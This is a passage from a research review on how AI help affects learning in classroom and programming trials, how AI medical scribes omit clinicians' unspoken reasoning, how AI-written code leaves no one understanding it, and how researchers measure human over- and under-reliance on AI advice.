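Students with GPT Base used it as what the researchers called a "crutch" and then did worse on their own. In a survey that KQED describes, they did not think the chatbot had made them learn less.

This looks like the same failure as in the fraction experiments, but the plain chatbot's answers were often wrong. KQED reports that it solved the practice problems correctly only about half the time. Its method was wrong on 42% of them and its arithmetic on 8%. If a student studied a wrong method and then failed the test, model error caused at least part of the loss.

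Unlike the plain chatbot, the guided tutor gave hints and had the correct solutions to work from. We therefore can't tell whether its students avoided the loss because they had to do the thinking, because they weren't misled, or both. A fourth group with a plain chatbot that was always right would have separated these explanations.

Grace Liu and colleagues tested something close to that missing group, though with different people and a much shorter session, and still found a loss. Errors therefore probably don't explain all of the Turkish result. The finding also suggests that newer models won't remove the problem. GPT-4 often failed at high-school maths in 2023, whereas current models rarely do, so a student today can copy far more answers without finding a mistake that would make them stop and think.

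Students who used the guided tutor did more than twice as well in practice as those with no AI, but no better in the test. A school that judged the tutor by practice scores would have overestimated how much it helped students learn.

### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

Working programmers often have to learn on the job, with a deadline and an AI that can do the work for them. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who knew Python but not Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. The engineers had to build two features with Trio and then take a quiz on it. Half of them could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o while they programmed.

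The assistant was an old model even then, but it could see the engineer's code and produce complete, correct code for both tasks when asked. Engineers who used it finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. On the quiz, which everyone took without AI, they averaged 50%, and those who hadn't used the assistant averaged 67%.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code doesn't work. Engineers without AI ran into more errors while building the features and had to fix them on their own, which is probably how they learned to debug. Debugging is also the skill an engineer needs most when checking AI-written code.

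Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and grouped the AI users by how they worked. Three patterns went with average quiz scores below 40%. Some engineers had the assistant write everything. Others started by asking a question or two and gradually handed over the rest, or kept asking it to fix or check their code. Engineers scored 65% or more on average if they

- asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves,
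- asked for explanations along with the code, or
- had the assistant generate code and then asked follow-up questions until they understood it.

In the last of these, the engineers took the complete answer first, as the low scorers did, but they still learned, provided they then worked out why it was correct. Those who asked only about concepts also finished fairly quickly. Among the AI users, only those who handed over everything were faster.

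These groups contained between two and seven people each, and the engineers chose their own way of working. Those who asked why code worked may have been more curious programmers who would have learned more under any conditions. The study randomised only the comparison behind the gap between 50% and 67%, so the patterns are a plausible guess about how to avoid that gap.

### Trials in which students learned more

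The wider evidence gives schools less reason to keep AI out of lessons than these experiments do. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) averages 14 other studies and finds that AI raised learning by 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). Its own experiment found a gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation, but students with access to the AI were also more likely to break the rules on one of the tests, so some of them may have had help that wasn't allowed.

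Two large trials from 2026, each lasting weeks or months, also found gains. *Teaching with Gemini*, by the LearnLM Team at Google and Fab AI (2026), covers 1,763 students in 48 maths classrooms in Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly chose half the classrooms in each school and grade to use Guided Learning, a tutoring feature of Google's Gemini, in half their maths lessons for eight weeks. The other classrooms continued with ordinary lessons. Teachers in both groups had the same one-day training.

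Students in the Gemini classrooms scored 0.258 standard deviations higher at the end of the trial (0.027 to 0.488), enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. An outside company wrote and scored the tests without knowing which classrooms had used Gemini, which is reassuring in a trial that Google ran on its own product.

The lessons left little room for copying answers. The teacher set the objectives and wrote the opening prompts, and then pairs of students worked with Gemini on a shared device, one typing and the other taking notes. The class discussed the work afterwards. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76.4% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2.1%. (Another Gemini model did this classification, so the exact figures deserve some caution.)

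Stronger students gained more. The estimated benefit rose by 0.195 standard deviations for each standard deviation of prior skill. If the relationship is linear, a student one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06 standard deviations, while a student one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45. The researchers suggest that reading difficulties and unfamiliarity with computers may have held weaker students back. Students may also need to know some maths already to answer a guiding question usefully.

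The second trial, reported in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), took almost the opposite approach to design by letting each instructor decide which AI tools to build. The study enrolled 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. Some classes got their AI tools straight away and others a term later. Instructors built practice tutors, coaches that asked questions, and simulated clients for students to interview. Most of them required students to try a problem and explain their reasoning before seeing an answer.

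Li and colleagues measured learning mainly with supervised, in-person exams on paper. Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations in the student-level analysis (interval 0.06 to 0.59) and by 0.26 in the class-level analysis (0.02 to 0.51). Both intervals reach close to zero, so the true gain could be small. Students most often praised the tools for practice and exam preparation, and some of the gain may reflect better preparation for one instructor's exam more than a deeper grasp of the subject.

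Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, who ran the Turkish experiment with others, also worked on this trial. The two results are compatible because students in Turkey could use a general chatbot to finish the exercise, whereas in the university trial someone who knew the course had thought about what students should still do themselves.

### Lower grades at the University of Maryland

Another trial that involved instructors had a much worse result. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Jing Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 30 instructors at the University of Maryland, with 2,379 students, to teach their courses with or without an AI study assistant. (Jing Liu is not the Liu of the fraction experiments.) The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on materials the instructor selected.

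In sections where students had access to the assistant, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower than in other sections of the same course. Across all courses, the estimated difference was 0.29 standard deviations, which was not significant at the 5% level. Recorded participation in online course activities fell by 0.90 standard deviations. Students who were the first in their family to attend university seemed to lose more than twice as much as the others.

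Too few students used the assistant for it to plausibly explain the whole drop of 0.37 standard deviations, though the result resembles the Turkish one on a larger scale. Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those used it just once. If the whole effect came from the students who used it, and use was similar across the sections, each of them would have had to lose about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 divided by 0.15), enough to take a typical student to the bottom 1% of the class.

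So either the assistant affected students who didn't use it, or something else lowered the grades. Jing Liu and colleagues say the results must be interpreted in light of the wider AI environment at the university. For instance, an official chatbot on the course page might have encouraged students to use ChatGPT more freely. Ordinary differences between instructors could also explain the lower grades. The trial included thousands of students but randomised only 30 instructors, so a few strict markers or unusually good teachers in one group could shift the average a lot.

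The final grade is also a poor measure of learning because it can include homework and participation as well as exams. The drop in recorded participation covers assignments, quizzes and discussion posts, so some students may have lost marks for work they didn't hand in, regardless of how much they had learned.

When students used the assistant, it mostly gave them answers. It could guide them towards a solution, but it answered directly by default, and only two instructors had the guided mode switched on at the end of the term. About 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% involved practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on the student's own work. This kind of use did harm in Turkey, but too few students used the assistant for this to explain the grades. The trial is better evidence that students ignore a tool nobody asks them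 to use. Palmer (2026) reports in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that the university was still holding off on a wider release in October 2026.

### What could explain the split

Setting Maryland aside, the clearest difference between the studies is whether the AI could do the work that was meant to teach the student.

| Study | Could the AI finish the exercise for the learner? | Result without AI |
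|---|---|---|
| Grace Liu and colleagues, fractions and reading | Yes | Worse |
| Shen and Tamkin, new library | Yes | Worse |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Yes, though often wrongly | Worse |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | It was told to give hints | No difference |
| *Teaching with Gemini* | Rarely did | Better |
| Li and colleagues | Usually only after the student had tried | Better |

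A correct answer to a fraction problem removes the reason to work on it, but students still have a reason to read a textbook passage after an AI explains it, particularly when an exam is coming. This may be why even freely available AI can help people who are studying rather than doing exercises. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (2025), 334 university students prepared for an exam on which they were paid for doing well, and those with an AI tutor scored 0.23 standard deviations higher than those with only the textbook. The students in the fraction experiments had no such reason to learn, since they were paid the same however well they did.

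However, hints alone are not enough. The Turkish tutor only prevented a loss in learning, and The Hechinger Report notes that tutors designed to withhold answers have not consistently beaten learning without AI. Such tutors can also be hard to build. One instructor in the 19-university trial rewrote a chatbot's prompt several times, but it still gave away the answers to discussion questions.

Who decides when to use the AI may matter as much as what it provides. Knowledge at Wharton describes a study of people learning chess in which help on demand harmed learning. The learners knew that asking too often was bad for them, but asked anyway when they faced a difficult position. Advice to use AI responsibly is unlikely to help people who already agree with it. In Sierra Leone, the teacher decided when the whole class would use the AI, and 69% of students completed the 12 hours the researchers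 had asked for.

A teacher's involvement also gets more students to use the tool. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes another of Jing Liu's studies, in which teachers in Arizona could assign problems on Goblins, a maths site with an AI tutor. Half of the 6,000 students solved at least two problems a week, a high rate for educational software. Those students scored higher in maths at the end of the year than similar students who used it less, but they may have been keener, so the study doesn't show that they learned anything from Goblins.

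The alternative to AI also differed. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, particularly in rural areas, so an AI tutor may add more there than in a school where students can already get help. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) used a tougher comparison, human tutoring. In this trial, 165 students in five UK secondary schools got online maths help either from human tutors or from a Google model whose messages a human tutor checked and could rewrite. Students helped by the supervised model went on to solve 66.2% of problems on a new topic, compared with 60.7% for those with human tutors alone. Because a tutor approved every message, the result reflects the tutors' work as much as the AI's.

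No trial has varied all of these features one at a time. Li and colleagues couldn't tell which of their instructors' designs worked. The Sierra Leone trial had no classrooms using ordinary Gemini, so it can't show that Guided Learning did better than a plain chatbot would have in the same well-planned lessons. The pattern in the table is persuasive mainly because it appears in such different settings.

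### From ten minutes to several years

Most of the studies that found harm were short. Grace Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after about ten minutes of help, and say they don't know whether the effect would last for hours or days. Shen and Tamkin's engineers took their quiz straight after programming. The Turkish experiment covered four sessions. The chess study is an exception. Its researchers tested people again weeks after training ended and found the gap was still there.

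An effect measured over ten minutes can't simply be scaled up to a year of a student's AI use, because it may shrink or grow with repetition, and a short experiment can't show which. It could shrink if people adapt. An engineer who hands over the first task and then can't fix a bug in the second has a good reason to ask for explanations next time. But school subjects build on each other, so the effect could also grow as each skipped exercise makes the next one harder to do unaided and the AI more tempting.

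The longer trials found gains, but they tested carefully planned uses, so they don't show what happens to students who routinely paste their homework into a chatbot for years. Even in the 19-university trial, few classes used the tools for a second or third term, so it can't show whether the gains persist after the novelty wears off.

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that usage records show which tasks people do with AI, but not whether they become more able to do those tasks alone. An expert saving time and a beginner avoiding practice can leave the same record. Fan does not claim that AI has eroded skills across the population, only that existing measurements can't show whether it has. She proposes linking people's usage records, with their consent, to regular tests without AI, while randomly varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints or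 feedback.

Such a study would be slow, and a comparison group would be hard to find. Students in the control group of a school trial can now use a free chatbot at home that solves their exercises correctly. If they do, the trial will compare one kind of AI use with another, and a loss that affects both groups equally won't appear in the results.

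## Medical notes and computer code that leave out the reasons

People who later rely on a medical note or computer program written by an AI can miss the reasoning behind it, even if everything in it is correct, just as a student does when copying a correct answer.

The main example in medicine is the ambient scribe, a tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the doctor to check and sign. Scribes seem to make doctors' work less tiring, and some save time. But a scribe can only use what is said aloud, and doctors don't say everything they think.

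### From the conversation to the signed note

*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes how AI drafts a medical note. A microphone picks up the conversation, and speech-recognition software transcribes it and tries to label who said what. A language model then turns the transcript into a draft note in the required format. The doctor corrects the draft and signs it, and is responsible for its contents from then on.

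Each step uses only the previous step's output. If a doctor notices something or rules something out without saying so aloud, the transcript won't contain it, and a better language model can't recover it. The model could guess, but the note would then present a guess as the doctor's reason. A scribe with access to the patient's records might add test results and medicines, but not what the doctor concluded from them.

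Here is an invented example. A 68-year-old woman has had a sore, slightly swollen calf since an afternoon of gardening. She takes apixaban, a blood thinner, for an irregular heartbeat. Her doctor considers a clot in the leg, which could travel to the lungs, but decides against a scan because apixaban makes a clot unlikely and is also a standard treatment for one. She tells the patient only that it looks like a strained muscle. The scribe drafts this note:

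> Three days of left calf pain and mild swelling after gardening. Takes apixaban for atrial fibrillation. Impression: calf strain. Plan: rest, paracetamol, return if worse.

Every line of the note is true, and the doctor signs it. Two weeks later the patient has blood in her urine, and a second doctor stops the apixaban while he investigates. She mentions that her calf is still sore. He sees "calf strain" in the notes and doesn't order a scan, although the reason for not scanning her leg no longer applied once he stopped the drug. One more sentence in the note would have warned him: "Clot considered, not scanned because on apixaban; reconsider if stopped."

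The scribe's output was accurate in this case because it correctly recorded what people said. If the first doctor had explained her reason aloud and the scribe had left it out, that would have been a model error.

The doctor might also have left the reason out of a note she typed herself. In *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* (Cresswell, Rose and colleagues, 2026), a GP interviewed for the study described experienced colleagues who write little more than "saw patient, patient is fine". But a doctor who types can put a thought straight into the note, while one who uses a scribe has to notice that it is missing from a draft that already looks finished. Kuhn points out that omissions may be harder to spot than incorrect additions. The doctor may be especially likely to miss this one because she already knows the reason.

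### What doctors leave unsaid

*Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* (Huang, Jelich and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 family doctors in the Toronto area who had used AI scribes. Fourteen described notes that lacked information nobody had said aloud. One doctor had talked with a patient about weight loss, nutrition and blood pressure. They both knew the patient had metastatic cancer, so neither mentioned it, and it was missing from the note.

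Doctors also deliberately keep some things from the patient. One doctor told a patient she had felt a lump that needed further investigation, and only later added to the note that the mass was large, fixed to the chest and concerning. Others found it awkward to list aloud the signs they had looked for and not found. Those signs mean little to a patient but show a later doctor what has been ruled out.

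In Cresswell's study of a pilot in the English NHS, participants noted that the scribe had trouble capturing the reasoning behind their questions, and several began to explain their thinking aloud. Some thought this was good practice anyway, but others found it disruptive, and one GP described speaking "as if there was a ghost in the room". Ten of the Toronto doctors thought that talking for the scribe also helped patients understand. A note made with a scribe can therefore contain more reasoning than the doctor would have typed, as long as the doctor can say that reasoning in front of the patient.

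Both studies rely mainly on interviews with doctors who had chosen to try the technology. They show that the problem occurs, but not how often it affects a later decision.

### Omissions and false statements

Audits of scribes mostly count a different kind of omission, in which the scribe leaves out something that was said. A better scribe would make fewer of these errors and fewer false statements.

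In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes, which produced 565 notes. AI reviewers compared the notes with the transcripts and confirmed at least one error in 31.3% of the notes. Some errors were false statements, such as when two of the products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. About 15.4% of the notes left something out.

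Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors in this audit, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier ones. Much of that gap could come from how researchers count errors. When Fox and colleagues loosened the standard for confirming an error, the share of suspected errors that the same AI reviewer confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Comparing omission rates from different studies therefore can't establish which scribe is better.

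Two other studies found that omissions were much more common than invented facts. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* reports that Song and colleagues found six omissions and one invented fact in 50 notes. Grolleau and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable model, on 100 clinical summaries and found omissions in 25 and hallucinations in two.

Comparisons of AI and human notes give conflicting results. Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the US Veterans Health Administration had 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers write up five simulated visits. The human notes scored higher for all five, according to HealthDay (2026). The gap was largest for a case of back pain, where the human notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3. Overall, the AI notes fell furthest behind on thoroughness. The recordings were difficult, since two included accented speech,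 one had background noise, and in another the speakers wore masks, according to NEJM Clinician.

In the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), people and AI scribes wrote notes from the same recordings. Neither had access to the original doctor's unspoken thoughts, so the gap in quality shows how much audible information the AI scribes lost or organised badly.

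*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared AI notes with the notes clinicians had written for the same appointments. The AI notes scored slightly higher, at 37.06 out of 40 against 34.6, and were more thorough but a little less accurate. The study had only 18 pairs of notes, but the result is plausible because clinicians in a busy clinic may write less than people asked to produce a note from a recording. A score like this also can't show when both notes leave out a reason.

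A longer note isn't always more complete. *Ambient scribe in general practice* (van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues, 2026) covers 535 consultations with 12 Dutch GPs, from before and after the doctors began using an AI scribe. With the scribe, the section for the patient's account was about 15% longer, but the notes recorded about 20% fewer symptoms.

### Benefits in randomised trials

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two AI scribes or to their usual way of working. Doctors given Nabla spent 9.5% less time on notes than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%), while those given Microsoft's DAX Copilot showed no significant change. The trade magazine 24x7 reported that Nabla users' average time per note fell from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds, while the control group's fell by 18 seconds. The doctors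 used the scribes in only about 30% of visits, so the saving on each scribed note may have been larger.

Both scribes seemed to reduce workload and exhaustion, although the researchers say larger trials need to confirm these secondary results. A second trial, with 66 practitioners in two US states, supports the findings. Practitioners reported less exhaustion and disengagement while they had a scribe, and spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on notes, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*.

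Neither trial tested whether another doctor could work out from the notes why the first had made a decision.

### Is writing the note part of thinking?

Some doctors object to scribes even when the notes are complete, because they believe that writing the note is how they work out what they think. A hospital doctor in Cresswell's study called dictating a letter "the process of thinking about the facts". *The Silent Consultation, Where's Wally? & Nobody's Story* (Hassey and Gooch, 2026) argues that scribes may remove the moments in which clinical thinking happens. If so, using a scribe could worsen doctors' decisions as well as their records.

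Little direct evidence supports this. One of the 12 Dutch GPs said that summarising was part of their clinical reasoning and that the scribe could take it away. But some of the others said the scribe helped them think in a more structured way.

There is slightly more evidence about memory, but it is also mixed. Five of the 17 Toronto doctors said they remembered patients less well when a scribe wrote the notes. One used to recall a whole visit within 15 seconds of glancing at an old note, but couldn't with the scribe's notes. But in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*, clinicians said the AI's notes helped them recall visits in more detail than they would have recorded themselves. Both could be true, since a detailed note can make up for a weaker memory if it contains the facts the doctor has forgotten.

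An experiment at Yale came closer to testing the effect on reasoning. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (2026), 47 first-year medical students wrote up a simulated patient, then saw an AI's note on the same visit and revised their own. Their scores for assessing the patient hardly changed (from 79.3 to 78.7 out of 100). But the students had done their thinking before they saw the AI's note, so the experiment can't show what happens when the AI writes first. More than half of them said the AI had left out important details.

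*Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (2026), a study of 20,302 primary care notes in Massachusetts, found that notes by AI scribes recorded more psychiatric symptoms than other notes. Yet the odds that the doctor made a psychiatric referral, gave a new diagnosis or prescribed an antidepressant were 17% lower in visits with an AI scribe than in visits without a scribe (odds ratio 0.83, 0.72 to 0.95). Doctors who don't write up the symptoms themselves may be less likely to act on them.

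If that were the explanation, human scribes should have a similar effect, because they also write the note for the doctor. In visits with a human scribe, the odds were about the same as without one (0.97, 0.85 to 1.11). But the two intervals overlap, so the comparison is inconclusive. Doctors who chose AI scribes may also have differed in other ways.

Writing notes plausibly helps doctors think, particularly trainees, who learn to reason partly by writing them. But none of these studies randomly assigned doctors either to write their notes or to edit an AI's draft, and then tested their reasoning.

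### Code that works but nobody can explain

A doctor who uses a scribe still knows her reasons even if the note omits them, but when an AI agent writes a program, perhaps no one ever knew why the program works as it does.

In his 1985 essay *Programming as Theory Building*, the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' heads, and that the code is secondary. Someone who has the theory can explain how the program relates to its task, say why each part is the way it is, and judge how to change it.

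Naur's main example was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. A second team took it over to extend it. They had the code, full documentation and advice from the original team, but they still proposed patches that ignored what the design already made possible and would have ruined its simplicity. The original programmers saw the problem at once and suggested simple changes that fitted the design. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) quotes Naur's conclusion that the code and documentation were "insufficient as a carrier of some of the most important design ideas". He called a program dead once the team that held its theory had broken up. Nobody could then change it intelligently, even if it still ran and was useful.

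By that definition, a program written by an AI agent could be dead from its first day. Suppose an agent writes billing software that rounds the tax on each item before adding up the total. A customer's contract requires this, and a programmer mentioned it in a chat that nobody kept. A year later, someone asks whether the software could round only the total. The tests pass either way because none of them checks for the difference, and no one on the team knows whether the change is safe. The code was correct, so a more accurate agent would have left them in the same position.

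Experiments suggest that people understand less of the code when an agent writes it. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people using coding agents did better on an initial programming task than people using chatbots, but understood the resulting code much less well (by more than 0.8 standard deviations). The agents' advantage did not carry over when people had to extend the code, but people still preferred them. Novices with agents submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less. The engineers in Shen and Tamkin's study showed a similar gap between finishing a task and understanding it, scoring lower on a quiz if they had used an assistant.

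These experiments tested individuals on short tasks, while Naur was concerned with teams that maintain a program for years. The evidence about teams comes mostly from what programmers report. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), programmers described "comprehension debt", which builds up when agents produce code faster than people can understand it. Agents often added new layers of code instead of reorganising existing code, and teams put off understanding the code for as long as it worked. When a bug appeared, some gave the code back to the AI. "People cannot understand the code, so we let AI inspect it," one said. They then ran tests to check that the repair hadn't broken anything else.

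This can keep a program running, and it may be reasonable if a capable AI is always available. But the team can't learn from tests what the program should do in a situation nobody foresaw, and each repair that people don't understand makes them more dependent on the AI for the next one.

AI-written code also makes it harder to know whom to ask about the code. Companies have often assumed that whoever wrote a piece of code understands it. *The Substrate Collapse* (2026) argues that this assumption fails when AI writes the code, so companies would have to judge who understands it by what programmers can demonstrably do with it.

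### Could AI keep better records of reasons?

*Knowledge as Code* reverses Naur's argument. Coding agents keep no memory between sessions, so any information they need about a program has to be written down, mainly in the code. Other people can then inspect and test it, which they can't do with a theory in a programmer's head.

However, code shows what a program does, not which alternatives someone rejected or why. The billing software's code would show that it rounds each item, but not that a contract requires it. To remedy this, *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) proposes writing programs as readable explanations with the code embedded in them. It holds that well-written prose can convey a program's theory.

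Naur's second team had extensive written documentation and still didn't understand the purpose of the design. An AI agent might do better, because it can reread all the documentation before every change, which few people would do. Written explanations are therefore probably more useful now than in 1985, but rereading them only helps if someone wrote down the reason for the design.

Where nobody recorded the reason for a decision, an AI may try to reconstruct it. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated an AI's summary of a simulated patient's record above a clinician's in 25 of 70 cases, partly because the AI left out less. But one AI summary stated that a doctor had increased a diabetes drug "due to worsening control". According to the full record, the doctor increased it because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and the blood test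 that would show worsening hadn't been done yet.

A reader who trusted that summary would think the patient's diabetes was getting worse. The rater caught the error only because the true reason was in the record. If the doctor had never recorded that reason, the invented one would have been very hard to challenge.

It is safer for the person who knows the reason to record it at the time. Some of the Toronto doctors already do this after the patient leaves. One, for example, tells the scribe to add a line about the patient's severe health anxiety. Programmers could likewise keep their instructions to an agent, and the reasons for them, with the code.

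Giving a reason for every decision would use up much of the time the AI saves, and people may find it tedious, as the child welfare screeners did when they had to justify each override. It makes more sense to ask for a reason only where a later reader could go wrong without it, such as when a doctor rules out a dangerous diagnosis or a decision depends on something that may change.

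## How to detect these failures and tell them from model error

A record of only final decisions can't show whether the AI, the person or the exchange between them caused a mistake. Researchers also need to know the AI's answers and what the person answered before seeing them. For example, a person could answer 100 yes-or-no questions, then see an AI's answers to the same questions and decide again.

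| Who was right alone | Cases | Right after the person saw the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 60 |
| Only the AI | 25 | 14 |
| Only the person | 10 | 6 |
| Neither | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 80 |

Alone, the person gets 70 cases right and the AI gets 85. Together they get 80, so the AI helps the person, but the pair does worse than the AI alone. In 95 cases at least one of them is right, so someone who always knew whose answer to take would get 95. The pair misses 15 of those cases. In 11 of them, the AI is right but the person doesn't use its answer. In the other four, the person gives up a right answer for the AI's wrong one.

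The three totals (70, 85 and 80) don't show this. A stubborn person who kept all ten of their own right answers but accepted only ten of the AI's 25 would also have scored 80, and would need to listen to the AI more. A deferential person who gave up all ten and accepted 20 of the 25 would have had the same score, but would need to hold on to their own judgement.

### Two reliance rates

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, tell such people apart with two rates:

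- AI reliance is how often the person switches to the AI's answer when only the AI was right. In the example it is 14/25, or 56%.
- Self-reliance is how often the person keeps their own answer when only they were right. Here it is 6/10, or 60%.

Measuring either rate requires the person to answer before seeing the advice. Otherwise, when someone agrees with a correct AI, researchers can't tell whether the advice changed the person's mind. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) also describes this problem. In the example, the person's final answer matched the AI's in 74 of the 85 cases where the AI was right, or 87%. That is much higher than 56% because it includes 60 cases where the person already had the right answer.

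The rates leave out the 65 cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can observe a choice between two identical answers. But agreement can still do harm, as in the quiz tournament described in *AI, Take the Wheel*, where teams gave their own answer and then saw suggestions from two AIs. When one AI gave the same wrong answer as the team and the other gave the right one, the team failed to switch 64.5% of the time. The rates also leave out correct answers that people and AI work out together. Teams in the tournament reached the right answer in 5.5% of cases where neither they nor the AIs had it at first.

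Similar rates can also mean very different numbers of errors. The person in the example made 11 errors by rejecting 44% of the useful advice, but four by accepting 40% of the harmful advice. And a rate based on ten cases is imprecise. If the person kept their own answer in six of ten cases, their true rate could be anywhere from roughly 30% to 85%.

The rates are also "outcome-graded" in Fok and Weld's sense, because they count every rejection of a correct answer as a mistake, even when the person had good reason to doubt it. Asking people for a first answer may change that answer. The kidney specialists who knew AI help was coming gave surprisingly poor first diagnoses.

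### Following the AI too rarely, or in the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate how often people follow an AI from how well they choose when to follow it. They look only at disagreements between the person and the AI. The example has 35 of these, and the person followed the AI in 18, rightly in 14 and wrongly in four. The ideal number was 25, so by this definition the person under-relied on the AI, even though they also accepted some bad advice.

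Guo and colleagues then calculate the best score someone could get by following the AI exactly as often as this person did. To get that score, they would follow the AI in 18 cases where only the AI was right and keep all ten of their own right answers, for a total of 60 + 18 + 10 = 88.

| | Score |
|---|---|
| Best possible choice between the two answers | 95 |
| Best possible choice while following the AI in only 18 disagreements | 88 |
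| The better of the two alone (the AI) | 85 |
| What the person scored | 80 |

The seven points between 95 and 88 are the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too rarely. The eight points between 88 and 80 are the discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. The person followed the AI four times when it was wrong. If they had rejected its advice in those four cases and followed it in four of the cases where they wrongly rejected it, they would have gained four points from each change.

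To compare experiments, Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the most that good collaboration could have improved on the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. Here that is 95 − 85 = 10, so the reliance loss becomes 0.7 and the discrimination loss 0.8. When the two losses add up to more than 1, the pair has done worse than its better member alone.

The two losses need different remedies. Telling the person that the AI is right 85% of the time might persuade them to follow it more often, which would recover some of the seven points. They still wouldn't know which answers to doubt, so recovering the other eight points would require information about where the AI tends to go wrong.

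This distinction changed the interpretation of an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law-school admission test with an AI's advice. Explanations didn't improve their results, and Bansal's team suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this lowered their scores very little. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Lowering people's general trust in the AI would therefore have helped little.

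Their method can also show that an experiment had little chance of finding complementarity. In a study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even picking the better of the two answers every time would barely have beaten the AI alone. The participants' failure to beat it is therefore weak evidence of how well people can work with AI.

The score of 95 in the example is achievable only if the person can recognise the right answer every time. Suppose the only clue is a visible warning sign, which appears in ten of the 35 disagreements. The person is right in seven of those ten, and the AI is right in 22 of the other 25. The person's best strategy is to trust their own judgement when the sign appears and follow the AI otherwise, which scores 60 + 7 + 22 = 89. The avoidable loss is then nine points, not 15, because the person doesn't have enough information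 to recover the other six.

Real cases, such as written reviews, may each be unique, so it is hard to know what someone could have worked out from them. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate a range for the best possible score. They base the upper end on the known outcome of each case, which makes it too high, and calculate the lower end by grouping similar cases and finding the best choice for each group. Their framework also assumes a choice between two fixed answers, so it doesn't easily fit a radiologist's slider, which can stop halfway, or a conversation in which the AI's answer depends on what the person typed.

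### What a hundred experiments found on average

Many experiments report only totals. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 such results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the pairs did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 worse).

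How well human-AI pairs performed depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Pairs beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people outperformed the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone when it outperformed people. In one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks, people scored 81% at classifying pictures of birds, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pair 69%.

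Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. A weak participant may also have little to add to a strong AI, as in the hotel-review study that Guo and colleagues examined. In small experiments, comparing a human-AI pair with whichever of the two scored higher alone is slightly unfair to the pair, because the higher score may be partly luck.

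The type of task mattered too. Pairs lost 0.27 standard deviations on decisions between fixed options and gained 0.19 on tasks where people created something, such as text or images, although that gain could be due to chance. Only 34 of the 370 results came from creative tasks. Explanations and displays of the AI's confidence made no detectable difference, despite researchers' attention to them.

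Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, dispute the pessimistic reading of these averages. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 106 experiments and found that the typical study lasted a single session, with about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only ten papers included feedback, so most participants had little chance to learn in which cases the AI was reliable.

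| Studies in which the AI explained its answers | Pair compared with the better of the two alone (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| People learned whether they had been right | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| People got no feedback | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

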